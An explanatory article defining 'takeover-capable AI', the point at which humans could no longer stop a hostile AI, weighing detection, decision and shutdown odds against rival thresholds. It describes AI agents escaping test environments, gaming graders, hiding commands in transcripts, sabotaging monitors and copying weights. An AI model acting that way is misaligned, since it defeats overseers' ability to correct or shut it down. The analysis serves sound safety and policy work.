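# Takeover-capable AI: defining the point at which humans could no longer stop a hostile AI

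## Why ask whether humans could stop an AI

Takeover-capable AI is AI that humans would be very unlikely to stop, using any measures they could realistically take, if it were deliberately working against them. The term comes from the debate over AI takeover, in which AI systems could gain decisive power over human affairs by means that humans did not legitimately agree to. The definition takes into account both the AI and the people who would have to respond to it, whereas many attempts to define when AI becomes dangerous consider only the AI, such as how well it scores on tests, which jobs it can do, or how far it outperforms human experts.

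Suppose engineers at an AI company find in old logs that its most popular model has for months been weakening the software that monitors it and hiding the changes. Hospitals use the model to answer questions, banks use it to write code, and the company uses it for much of its own programming. To switch it off everywhere, the engineers first have to find out which data centres run copies, whether customers or thieves hold copies outside the company's reach, and whether the tools for revoking access contain code that the model wrote. Someone must also decide, on incomplete evidence, to cut off customers who depend on it. If the company and the authorities would very probably succeed at all this, the model is not takeover-capable.

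A company can order the worldwide withdrawal of a commercial AI model at short notice. Late on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disabled all access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also asked AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to revoke access for every user in every region (The Jakarta Post, *Anthropic disables top tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). This is only a partial precedent for stopping a hostile AI, because the models were new, nobody was accusing them of resisting, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover. A model that had worked against its developer for months would have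 had time to prepare, and the company would have reason to distrust any other model it had helped to build.

### Misalignment, ordinary and adversarial

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum to US policymakers by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), defines an AI as misaligned when its goals, and therefore its behaviour, depart from what its developers or deployers intended. Under this definition, a model that leaks a secret to pursue a goal nobody gave it is misaligned, but one that leaks a secret because it misread a file has made a mistake. In experiments, researchers have observed models commit sabotage, attempt blackmail and try to copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of their developer's custody. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues caution that behaviour in staged tests does not establish that deployed models will do the same.

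Misalignment includes behavior that departs from developers' intentions without threatening their control, such as flattering a user or reporting a task as finished after skipping the hard part. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the narrower term *adversarial misalignment* for AIs that act like insider threats. He compares them to spies in a workplace. Many ordinary employees have motives that conflict with their employer's, and they play office politics or seek a little more power for themselves. A spy has a hidden long-term objective opposed to the employer's and systematically undermines the employer's ways of discovering it. Larsen thought that models such as Claude Opus 4.6, current when he wrote, were misaligned only in the weaker sense, in that they were not consistently honest with him and often did not try as hard as they could.

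Security officials use "insider threat" more loosely. The US government definition that Pistillo and colleagues quote covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes carelessness. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, is closer to Larsen. It defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access in ways that could cause harm, and the definition works for AI if you replace "person" with "entity". Only deliberate threats matter for takeover-capable AI, because a careless system does not hide from the people trying to switch it off.

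AI researchers more often speak of *scheming*, which has a different meaning. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines a schemer as an AI that understands its training process and performs well in it specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Training adjusts a model according to a feedback signal, or reward. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that the standard training methods of the time would produce a schemer if applied to a goal-directed model that understood its own situation and had somewhat better than human ability.

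Larsen's term, adversarial misalignment, concerns what an AI does once people are using it. Adversarially misaligned AIs will often be schemers too, but not always. A model might perform well in training with no ulterior purpose, then, with much more time to think in deployment, conclude that power would serve its goals and start to undermine its overseers. It would be adversarially misaligned without ever having schemed in Carlsmith's sense. Carlsmith also notes that non-schemers can behave like schemers. For example, a model that wants only reward might fake good intentions, or even try to escape, to get it. People who have to stop an AI need to know what it is doing now more than why it behaved well in training.

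Real cases can be hard to classify. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems while working on security exercises. It found that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task. It found no evidence that they had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight, so on this reading they were seriously misaligned but not adversarial. This is the developer's own reading, and it has already changed once. Anthropic first described the events as closer to operational failures, but later decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts of what they believed.

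An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is harder to classify. Outside investigators found that about 700 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), all supposedly isolated from one another, had joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how to fool the program that scored their tests, and some disguised commands in their own transcripts. A spy might tamper with the record in this way, but probably not to get a better test score. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research who did most of the transcript analysis, thinks nobody has good methods for understanding what such swarms of agents are doing or aiming at. Even if Larsen's distinction is clear in principle, it may be difficult to apply to a thousand very long transcripts.

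### What counts as takeover

Greenblatt also offers a test for takeover in comments on *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under this test, AIs have taken over if they acquired their resources in ways that people would reasonably consider mostly illegitimate, even without a coup or violence. For example, AIs would have taken over if they captured governments through careful planning, in ways that citizens or leaders would strongly object to if they understood, even if many humans survived with a share of the resources.

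Greenblatt would not call it a takeover if AIs came to own most of the world through trade. This could happen if people knowingly built misaligned AIs and paid them wages, and the AIs formed a cartel to keep competition from driving those wages down to subsistence. He thinks this outcome is possible but not likely enough to change how he talks about the risk.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales looks at what humans would lose. Writers on takeover often show, at most, that AI systems might gain a great deal of power, meaning things such as money and technology that are useful for many goals. The claim that humans would lose power as a result needs its own argument.

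One party has *power over* another to the extent that it can get the other to do things it would not otherwise do. *Power to* is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, especially those involved in building a flourishing life. Having power over people does not necessarily disempower them. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power over people, "incapacitation" for damage to people's power to feed and house themselves, form relationships and lead meaningful lives, and "disenfranchisement" for the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

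These losses can occur separately. People living comfortably under AI rule might keep most of their power to live well but have no say in where society goes. Greenblatt's cartel could disenfranchise humanity without what he calls a takeover. In the definition of takeover-capable AI, "takeover" mainly means domination and disenfranchisement by illegitimate means, with or without material ruin. Bales doubts that there is good support for expecting the most radical losses. They would require extremely strong AI empowerment, which he thinks there is only a speculative case for expecting, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

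Bales distinguishes between having power and using it, which bears directly on the definition. On some accounts of domination, someone has illegitimate power over people as soon as they are able to exercise it, whether or not they ever do. An AI that humans could not stop would then plausibly dominate them already, even while it did everything they asked. Bales acknowledges that some will deny that unused power disempowers anyone, and focuses on power in active use. Both sides can accept that being able to take over is different from taking over.

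### Could it, would it try, and would it succeed?

People arguing about takeover often conflate three questions: whether an AI could take over, whether it would try, and whether its attempt would succeed. The definition of takeover-capable AI concerns ability. It assumes that the AI is hostile, much as a fire engineer assumes a fire and asks whether people could leave the building, without estimating how likely a fire is. An AI can therefore be takeover-capable even if it is benign, while a hostile AI running on a single laptop it cannot leave almost certainly isn't.

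In an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith made separate premises of the claims that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans and that this will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity. He assigned rough probabilities to the premises and arrived at about 5% for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. The same bookkeeping works for the three questions. For a given AI, the probability of takeover is approximately

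P(capable) × P(tries, if capable) × P(succeeds, if capable and trying),

plus a smaller term for an AI that falls short of the line, tries anyway and gets lucky. The definition pushes the last factor close to one, since humans are by hypothesis very unlikely to stop such an AI. With invented figures of 50%, 10% and 95%, the product is 4.75%. Anyone who took the 50% for the probability of takeover would overstate it about tenfold. Below the line the outcome of an attempt is much more open, because an AI may misjudge its chances and act too early.

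METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a similar division. METR, an independent evaluator, studied the most capable internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed what harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether attempts could succeed given the safeguards (opportunity). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. A small rogue deployment is far short of takeover. METR's categories also differ slightly from the ones used here, where the ability to take over includes part of "opportunity" because the AI would have to overcome human safeguards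 and responses.

An AI that is more able to take over may also be more likely to try. In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith compares an AI's choice to that of an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system. She will weigh the money against her contentment with the job, her scruples about what she would have to do, and the risk and consequences of failure. Most of these restraints are weaker for an AI that could easily take over in many different ways. It has little reason to fear failure, and it can probably find a way that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do, so even a mild preference for having power might lead it to try.

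A threshold that assumes a hostile AI leaves out efforts to give AI good motives. Carlsmith complains that discussions of AI safety focus too much on extremes, such as measures that must hold however bad the AI's motives are. Societies limit crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects a similar mixture to matter for AI. But assuming hostility helps identify the point at which restraints no longer work and human control depends almost entirely on the AI not wanting to end it. An estimate of risk that combined motives with capabilities would hide that point.

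### Why scores and labels do not settle it

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides its work in a similar way. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what models can do, from alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether models will misbehave when they get the opportunity. It describes the latter as a significantly harder scientific problem. Both kinds of evaluation measure the model, but whether humans could stop it also depends on where it runs, what it has access to and who is watching. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the same limitation, because it usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, which reveals little about the circumstances in which the AI is working.

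Deployment can change whether humans could stop an AI, even when its test scores stay the same. A model that one company runs in a single building, with staff who could manage without it, would be easier to stop than millions of copies of the same model working inside power companies, banks and defence ministries. Widespread deployment of this kind is plausible. Pistillo and colleagues report that GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users and that AI models now run on classified networks.

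Whether an AI could take over also depends on what other AIs exist. Carlsmith points out that when the first superintelligent system arrives, somewhat weaker AIs will already have been improving computer security and perhaps will be monitoring the new system, and rival developers will have strong systems of their own. These defenses could leave an AI unable to take over even if it could easily have done so against unaided humans. They could also fail badly if the defending AIs joined the AI they were guarding against or merely stopped following instructions.

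Low capability scores are more informative than high ones. A low enough score can rule out a takeover, because a model that cannot carry out a plan of more than a few steps will not defeat a determined human response in any of these settings. A high score does not show whether a model could defeat such a response.

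## The definition, clause by clause

An AI is takeover-capable if, supposing it were adversarially misaligned, humans would be very unlikely to stop it by any measure they could realistically take. Similar words often appear in predictions. *AI takeover*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists the advantages that software has over humans, such as needing no sleep and being able to run on any computer, and concludes that humans will be very unlikely to stop a takeover attempt. Unlike that forecast about AI in general, the definition is a test for one AI in one setting, and the result can depend on how you read each clause.

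### Supposing that the AI is hostile

Applying the definition involves imagining a hostile twin of the AI, with the same skills, number of copies and access, but with a hidden long-term objective opposed to its overseers'. The next step is to estimate how people would fare against the twin. The twin keeps any part of the real AI's reputation that it could have earned by pretending to be loyal. For example, if a bank lets a model approve payments unsupervised because it has made no serious errors in two years, the twin has the same clean record, since a competent hostile AI would also have behaved well for those two years.

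The definition leaves open when the twin became hostile. If it has been hostile since the end of its training, it may have spent months weakening monitoring software or placing copies of itself elsewhere, whereas a twin that turned hostile this morning has had no time to prepare. It seems better to assume the longer period, because people who come to suspect a deployed model will rarely know when it became hostile.

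It also makes sense to assume that every copy of the model is hostile, since they all run on the same weights. It is less clear whether to assume this of other models. An unrelated model from a rival company might help people resist, while one that the suspect model helped train might not. An estimate should state which other systems it treats as trustworthy, because this choice could change the result.

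### How unlikely is "very unlikely"?

The definition sets no numerical threshold. It is convenient to call an AI takeover-capable when the chance of stopping it is below 10%, though 5% or 15% would be about as easy to defend. The choice matters only for an AI near the threshold, where estimates will be rough anyway. If two careful people put the chance of stopping the same AI at 4% and 20%, they will learn more by finding out why they differ than by agreeing on a threshold.

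An AI that is not takeover-capable can still be very dangerous. If humans had an even chance of stopping a hostile AI, it would not be takeover-capable, but few people would want to run it. Limits on acceptable risk are usually far stricter. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a legal ceiling on the risk that each AI company may create. Its example allows roughly a 1% chance of irreversible AI takeover per company per month, which the paper acknowledges is enormously high in one sense. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

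A ceiling of that kind also accounts for the chance that the AI attempts a takeover, which the 10% convention leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 5% chance of attempting a takeover in a given month and that humans would have a 48% chance of failing to stop it. The risk for that month is 2.4%, more than twice the ceiling in the example, even though the AI is far from takeover-capable.

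### Who counts as "humans"

In a footnote, the AI Futures Project forecasters list possible markers for the moment of irreversible takeover. Two early markers are when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre and when the US government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies. A late marker is when more than a billion people are dead. The forecasters prefer the early markers because governments may lose the power to intervene well before a late marker appears, but they concede that the early markers are somewhat vague and may be harder to agree on.

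In the definition of takeover-capable AI, "humans" means everyone who might realistically act to stop the AI, including company staff, cloud providers, regulators, armies and foreign governments. An AI that could defeat only its own developer therefore does not meet the definition. For example, a chief executive who has lost control of a data centre may still be able to phone a government that can cut its power.

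The people able to stop a takeover attempt would probably change as it progressed. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario from Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. A rogue swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure, and finally the AIs overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, though he stresses that the timing is highly uncertain. At the start, a few engineers might be able to end the attempt. Later, many governments would have to act together, and they would have far more resources but probably take much longer to agree.

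The definition concerns people and institutions as they are, so adding up everyone's resources overstates what humans can do. Governments compete with one another, some firms would lose money in a shutdown, and a few people might side with the AI.

A national government is probably the most important of these actors. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Only about 8 of those percentage points come from scenarios in which a company leader acts without a head of government, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These figures combine gut estimates with a simple model. The reasoning applies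 less well to a hostile AI, which could gain influence inside a company that looked ordinary from outside. The government would still have the means to stop it but might see no reason to act.

### Which measures count

The word "any" includes drastic measures, such as cutting internet access or switching off data centres or power grids. "Realistically" excludes measures that people could physically take but would not. For example, engineers might be able to defeat a model by disconnecting a continent from the internet for a month. If the continent's governments would refuse to do this given any evidence they were likely to have, the option adds almost nothing to the chance of stopping the model.

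Cutting internet access belongs on the list because the internet may be where a hostile AI is hardest to reach. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reports Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents able to take over the entire internet could be 6 to 12 months away. Such a takeover could lead to attacks on power grids, water systems, transport and banks.

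Sceptics told Ortutay that the agents which broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 were pursuing goals that humans had set. The computing professor Vishal Misra said that the agents had done what their training taught them to do and that the security around them was extremely lax. Where the goals came from does not affect whether an AI is takeover-capable, because the definition already assumes hostility. The quality of the security matters a good deal, because if the agents got out through poor security, better security would improve the chance of stopping a hostile AI with the same skills.

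Preparation also affects what is realistic. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for responding once an AI is operating outside human control, and notes that very little existing work covers this. It divides the response into containing the AI and neutralising the threat, and adds a resilience programme of infrastructure and institutions that would limit the damage. A country may have every switch it needs but no official with the authority to order their use and no list of whom to call. Measures that depend on working out these arrangements during the emergency should be judged much less likely to work than measures that people have rehearsed.

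### How long people have, and whether delay is enough

The deadline is the point of no return, which *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as the time after which human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz lists it separately from the time of visible takeover, when AIs are clearly in charge, and the time when everyone is dead. A government that waited for visible takeover would probably act too late.

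The time available to stop a hostile AI is counted from when it begins to act, which may be long before anyone outside the company hears of it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) gives a chronology of the incidents at OpenAI. Agents began breaking loose inside the company in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. Large waves of online activity followed in June, and in July the agents started hacking other companies. OpenAI gave a partial public account at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that matters were much worse than it had implied. Anyone relying on public information to decide on a drastic measure would have lost at least two months. Nobody has shown that those agents were attempting a takeover, but an AI that was attempting one could have used that time to spread.

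Carrying out a decision also takes time. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares policies that wait until danger is close before halting AI development to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. The comparison also applies to emergency shutdowns. People will not know when the point of no return is, but if disconnecting a model everywhere takes three weeks, they have to start at least three weeks before it.

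A delay counts as stopping the AI only if people use it to remove the threat. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power companies devote to improving AI, starting in January 2027, would postpone an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more durable. One candidate is the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the US and China put off superintelligence until 2040. Larsen and Dean discuss postponing the creation of dangerous AI, but a similar argument applies to an AI already at large. A week without internet access stops such an AI if people use the week to find and delete its copies, but only contains it temporarily if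 it later resumes from a hidden backup.

A long interruption can cause only a short delay. When Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, other research continued, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days. Similarly, a hostile AI might lose little from a month disconnected from the internet if it could keep working inside the data centres. A reasonable rule is that people have stopped an AI once it no longer has a realistic route to takeover. If a different AI takes over later, that counts as a failure to stop the second AI.

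### Multiplying four chances

To stop a hostile AI, people must notice that something is wrong, decide on a measure in time, and carry it out, and the measure must then be sufficient. The chance of stopping the AI is the product of the chances of these steps:

P(stop) = P(notice) × P(decide in time, if they notice) × P(carry out, if they decide) × P(suffices, if they carry it out)

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding. The formula leaves out lucky escapes, such as a company retiring a model for commercial reasons without suspecting it was hostile.

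All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Notice | Decide in time | Carry out | Suffices | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic measure, willing society | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 52% |
| Drastic measure, reluctant society | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 6% |
| Mild measure, reluctant society | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | about 3% |
| Middling chances throughout | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | just under 10% |

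People have about a 52% chance of stopping the AI in the willing society but only about a 6% chance in the reluctant one, which makes the AI takeover-capable there under the 10% convention. The only difference is that leaders in the reluctant society are much less likely to order the drastic measure in time, perhaps because it would now be too disruptive or because the AI has helped talk them out of it. The measure has an 80% chance of working in both societies once people carry it out, so the AI is no better at surviving a shutdown in the reluctant one.

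The product can be no higher than its lowest factor. If leaders have only a 10% chance of deciding in time, the chance of stopping the AI is at most 10%, even if detection, execution and the measure itself never fail. In such a society, years of work on the off switch would improve that chance very little.

The definition covers any realistic measure, so it isn't enough to show that one measure would probably fail. Leaders in the reluctant society might readily agree to something milder, such as withdrawing the model from customers. In the table, this has only a 5% chance of being sufficient, so the AI still counts as takeover-capable. If it had a 30% chance, the product would be about 19%, and the AI would not be takeover-capable.

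The last case in the table has no obvious weak point. People are slightly more likely than not to succeed at each of the four steps, but they have to succeed at all of them, so their overall chance is just under 10%. Someone who examined each step separately might conclude that humans were in a tolerable position.

People may also get more than one try. If attempts were independent, a second one would raise the willing society's chance from 52% to about 77% and the reluctant society's from 6% to about 13%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because whatever made leaders hesitate the first time will often remain, and the AI will have seen what people are prepared to do. But a failed mild measure could also give leaders the proof of hostility they were waiting for.

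The steps are connected in other ways. An AI that people catch is more likely than average to be clumsy or still early in its preparations, so people who have noticed it may have a better chance at the later steps than they would in general. But if the AI has spent months corrupting both the monitoring system and the tools for revoking access, people will find it harder both to notice its actions and to carry out a response. Estimating the chance of success at each step as though the AI opposed only that step would make the overall estimate too high.

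### One model in two societies

The calculation implies that the same model can be takeover-capable in one society and not in another. Theft of the model's weights could make the difference, even though its skills would stay the same. Häggström reports Christiano's warning that AI companies' security is poor enough for foreign adversaries to steal model weights, which would make it harder to stop or slow AI development. Once a second country has a copy, the model will keep running even if the developer switches off every machine it owns.

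Handing important work to an AI can have a similar effect. Gizmodo reported on a scenario from a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, in which people realise what a misaligned AI is doing only after it controls critical infrastructure, when it might be too difficult to stop. Gizmodo judged this highly unlikely with the technology of the time.

More recent disagreements are partly about how much governments will depend on AI. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra describes a future in which a rogue swarm controls an AI company and the development of its later systems, while governments and militaries "may fully depend on these systems", which would let the swarm seize hard power. Steckler doubts that recent incidents are precursors to rogue AI overthrowing governments by military force, and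 thinks seizing hard power is much harder than many people suggest. Two people who agree about an AI's skills could still disagree about whether it is takeover-capable if only one of them expects armies to depend on it. But a takeover need not involve violence, so an AI could be takeover-capable even if it could not overthrow governments by military force.

### An aligned AI can be takeover-capable

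If engineers asked a benign but takeover-capable AI to shut down, it might comply at once. But they would be relying on its good behaviour, and would probably have no other way to stop it.

An obedient AI can also be dangerous. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) describes two dangers that could follow if humanity develops superhuman AI: a misaligned AI could seize power for itself, or a small group could control the AI and use it to seize power. The AI needs much the same abilities in both cases. Human backers could also make it harder to stop, for example by using their legal authority to protect its data centres.

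Some plans for advanced AI would deliberately create a takeover-capable AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls planning to let AIs take charge "handoverism". He thinks most AI companies and their leaders have no better plan, though they know people deeply dislike this one. The only less bad alternative he knows of is to refrain from building superintelligent AI. If people handed over control, they would need to be right about the AI's motives beforehand, because they would be very unlikely to correct a mistake afterwards.

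### Crossing the line without noticing

An AI could be pushed over the line by a new model, a new contract, an undiscovered theft, the retirement of a power company's last employee who could run the grid by hand, or a gradual change in ministers' willingness to order a shutdown. An AI company may announce a new model, but nobody is likely to announce that retirement. Mowshowitz expects humans to gradually lose the ability to change course, without one decisive moment, though he still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return.

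Becoming takeover-capable is different from reaching the point of no return. While a takeover-capable AI remains benign, people can still switch it off, retrain it or reduce their dependence on it. They can even make it no longer takeover-capable by training staff to run essential services without it. If the AI is hostile and has already secured its position, those options are gone, though the two situations might look the same from outside.

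### Does the definition mix two different things?

One could object that this definition mixes a property of the AI with a property of society. On this view, a scientific measure of danger should give the same result for the same model wherever it runs. Otherwise, a regulator's pre-release test will stop being valid as soon as hospitals and ministries adopt the model, and a developer may become responsible for a takeover-capable AI because of thousands of decisions that other people made.

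Similarly, whether one case of measles starts an outbreak depends on both the virus and how many people are immune. Epidemiologists therefore estimate both how many people one case would infect if nobody were immune and how many it will infect in the actual population. The first estimate may be useful to a virologist comparing diseases, but a health minister deciding whether to close schools needs the second. The comparison is imperfect because a hostile AI, unlike a virus, might deliberately try to weaken society's resistance.

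Decisions about AI are more like the minister's. A defence ministry choosing whether to build a model into its command systems needs to know whether anyone could stop that model afterwards. It cannot learn this from the model's skills alone, even if they meet a very demanding milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Defining the milestone by the tasks an AI can do makes it easier to forecast, because they can extrapolate from trends in AI progress without guessing how officials would behave in an emergency. But knowing when AI will reach the milestone would not show whether those officials could still shut it down.

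The objection does show that "takeover-capable" is incomplete without a place and a date. Testers should state which deployment a result covers and revisit the result when that deployment changes. The objection also shows that the definition cannot determine who is responsible when many small decisions together make an AI takeover-capable.

The definition also takes account of precautions, whether they act on the AI or on society. An example of the first kind is the AI Futures Project forecasters' suggestion to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, partly to delay the point at which AIs can sabotage that research. Gruetzemacher's resilience programme is an example of the second, and a measure based only on the model's skills would show no benefit from it. In the invented example, suppose the reluctant government rehearsed the decision to shut down, raising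 its chance of acting in time from 0.1 to 0.3. Without any change to the model, the chance of stopping the AI would rise from about 6% to about 19%, and the AI would no longer be takeover-capable.

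## Other ways to draw the line

Whether an AI counts as takeover-capable depends on a society's precautions as well as the AI's skills, so this line sometimes falls in a different place from other thresholds that people use for similar purposes. Some of those thresholds are based on what an AI could do against the rest of the world, and others on how much people can still change. A country could cross one threshold years before it crosses another.

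### Greenblatt's definition and its revision

Ryan Greenblatt has also used the term "takeover-capable AI", which he first defined in a footnote to a LessWrong post. An AI met his definition if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over, assuming that it was motivated to try and that no other actor had powerful AI. He included indirect routes. For example, the AI could escape and build a more powerful AI, under its own control, that then took over, or it could help its developers or a US adversary seize power.

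A commenter objected that the result depends mostly on the assumption that nobody else could have powerful AI. Under that assumption, a leading AI company or a rival government would gain a huge advantage over the rest of the world as soon as it developed stronger models. It might then have a better than 25% chance of taking over even if its present models were quite weak, so today's AI might already meet the definition. Without the assumption, though, whether a model meets the definition could change whenever a competitor released a better one.

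The commenter suggested asking instead when two particular events would be catastrophic. One is the theft of a model, which can be judged by comparing two futures. In one, developers immediately get security good enough to protect all their future models. In the other, thieves take the current models, and the developers then get the same security. The theft is catastrophic if it makes an AI-assisted takeover significantly more likely, perhaps at least twice as likely. A theft that raised the chance of takeover from 4% to 10% (invented figures) would qualify. The comparison gives developers good security in both futures because otherwise thieves would probably take next month's better model anyway, and this month's theft would seem to make little difference.

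The other event is the release of a power-seeking AI that nobody controls. Here the commenter compares developers who immediately become good judges of which models are too dangerous to deploy with developers who take six months longer. The commenter deliberately does not assume that developers become good at aligning their models, because that would remove one large danger from the comparison. Companies might have no aligned models good enough to compete, and would then have to choose between deploying misaligned ones and falling behind.

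These tests suit decisions about security and release because they measure how much harm one lapse would do. They are hard to apply because each requires forecasting two whole futures. The suggested ratio can also mislead. A theft that raised the chance of takeover from 0.1% to 0.2% would count as catastrophic, but one that raised it from 40% to 70% would not.

Greenblatt agreed that his notion was problematic and hard to reason with, but he had rejected the commenter's alternatives because they seemed even worse to think about. The commenter asked again why current AI did not meet Greenblatt's definition, and suggested requiring that the AI itself end up holding the power, even if humans helped it, including humans who believed that the AI was helping them.

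Greenblatt responded with a new definition, under which an AI is takeover-capable once plausible interventions on known human-controlled institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. An AI meets this definition if it could take over by itself despite such interventions. A rogue deployment inside OpenAI would not qualify if outsiders could defeat it by forcing the company to improve its security. An AI also meets the definition if a group of people could use it to take over almost at once and then resist anyone who tried to intervene.

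The commenter tested this on China, supposing that no other country could build powerful AI. They found it hard to see what plausible intervention would keep China's chance of a takeover below 25%, because China could develop its own supply chains and put factories and data centres underground. Greenblatt replied that he counted delay as success. He wanted to mark the stage when "aggressive intervention by a bunch of parties is potentially still too late".

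This revision is the rival threshold closest to asking whether humans could stop the AI, since both depend on what institutions could do. But Greenblatt's threshold is lower, because an AI with a 30% chance of taking over despite aggressive intervention would plausibly cross it, while humans would still have a 70% chance of stopping that AI. He also counts delay as a success in itself, whereas stopping an AI means leaving it no realistic route to takeover. Greenblatt pointed out that making the situation clear to the world becomes much less useful once an AI crosses his threshold. Anyone deciding how soon to publish evidence of danger therefore has a good reason to prefer his threshold, which comes earlier.

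### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The holder could be an AI, or a government or company that controls one. Carlsmith calls the advantage "unilateral" when a single AI has it. He thinks writers on AI risk have paid too little attention to the possibility that a group of AIs with different values could gain it only by working together.

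Bostrom's threshold accounts for everyone who might resist, including other AIs. It describes well who would win an all-out contest, but people might lose without resisting much. In the earlier example of the reluctant society, the AI is takeover-capable but has no decisive advantage on a natural reading, since it would probably lose to a determined response.

Gruetzemacher uses Bostrom's idea to separate emergencies in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. He thinks security engineering could move some scenarios from the second group to the first by preventing the AI from gaining a decisive advantage. His examples include switches that let humans physically shut down energy infrastructure quickly, and autonomous machines whose hardware requires cryptographic authorisation. Such measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent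 AI cannot get around, so they work without humans having to outwit it. If he is right, whether an AI can gain a decisive advantage depends partly on how people have built their infrastructure.

### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped found the AI Futures Project, argued that the date to plan around is when people working to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it significantly. This could be years before any AI holds political power. He applied the idea to career planning, since a plan that takes ten years to produce results is of little use if it will be too late to influence AI in five.

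He gave three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will soon release their own versions because there is too little time to convince them of the danger. In the second, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy and are so profitable that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing development or keeping AIs out of positions of power. In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously.

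The examples of the weak AIs and the persuasion tools do not require a takeover-capable AI to exist. People could reach the point of no return because of an AI that nobody has built yet, if they have already lost the chance to prevent it. Someone who checked only whether each existing model could be stopped would miss this. But the threshold requires a judgement about the whole world's future, so it would be hard to use in a rule about a particular model. It also depends on whose influence is in question, since a few safety researchers might lose theirs long before the US president did.

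Kokotajlo acknowledges that influence might fade over several years, and that this may already have begun. One critic objected that he treats gradual loss as an afterthought. In the critic's view, the loss really is gradual, and any single date only approximates it.

Others distinguish a hard point of no return, when AI can prevent people from switching it off, from a soft one, when people no longer want to. They might not want to because the AI is too entangled with the economy, the armed forces or their romantic lives, for instance. The soft point seems less final, because political will can return. If AI destroyed many jobs, voters might elect a government determined to stop it. Defenders of the idea reply that the soft point comes later, when AI has captured so much of public life that nobody has enough independent will left to govern it.

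### Before and after

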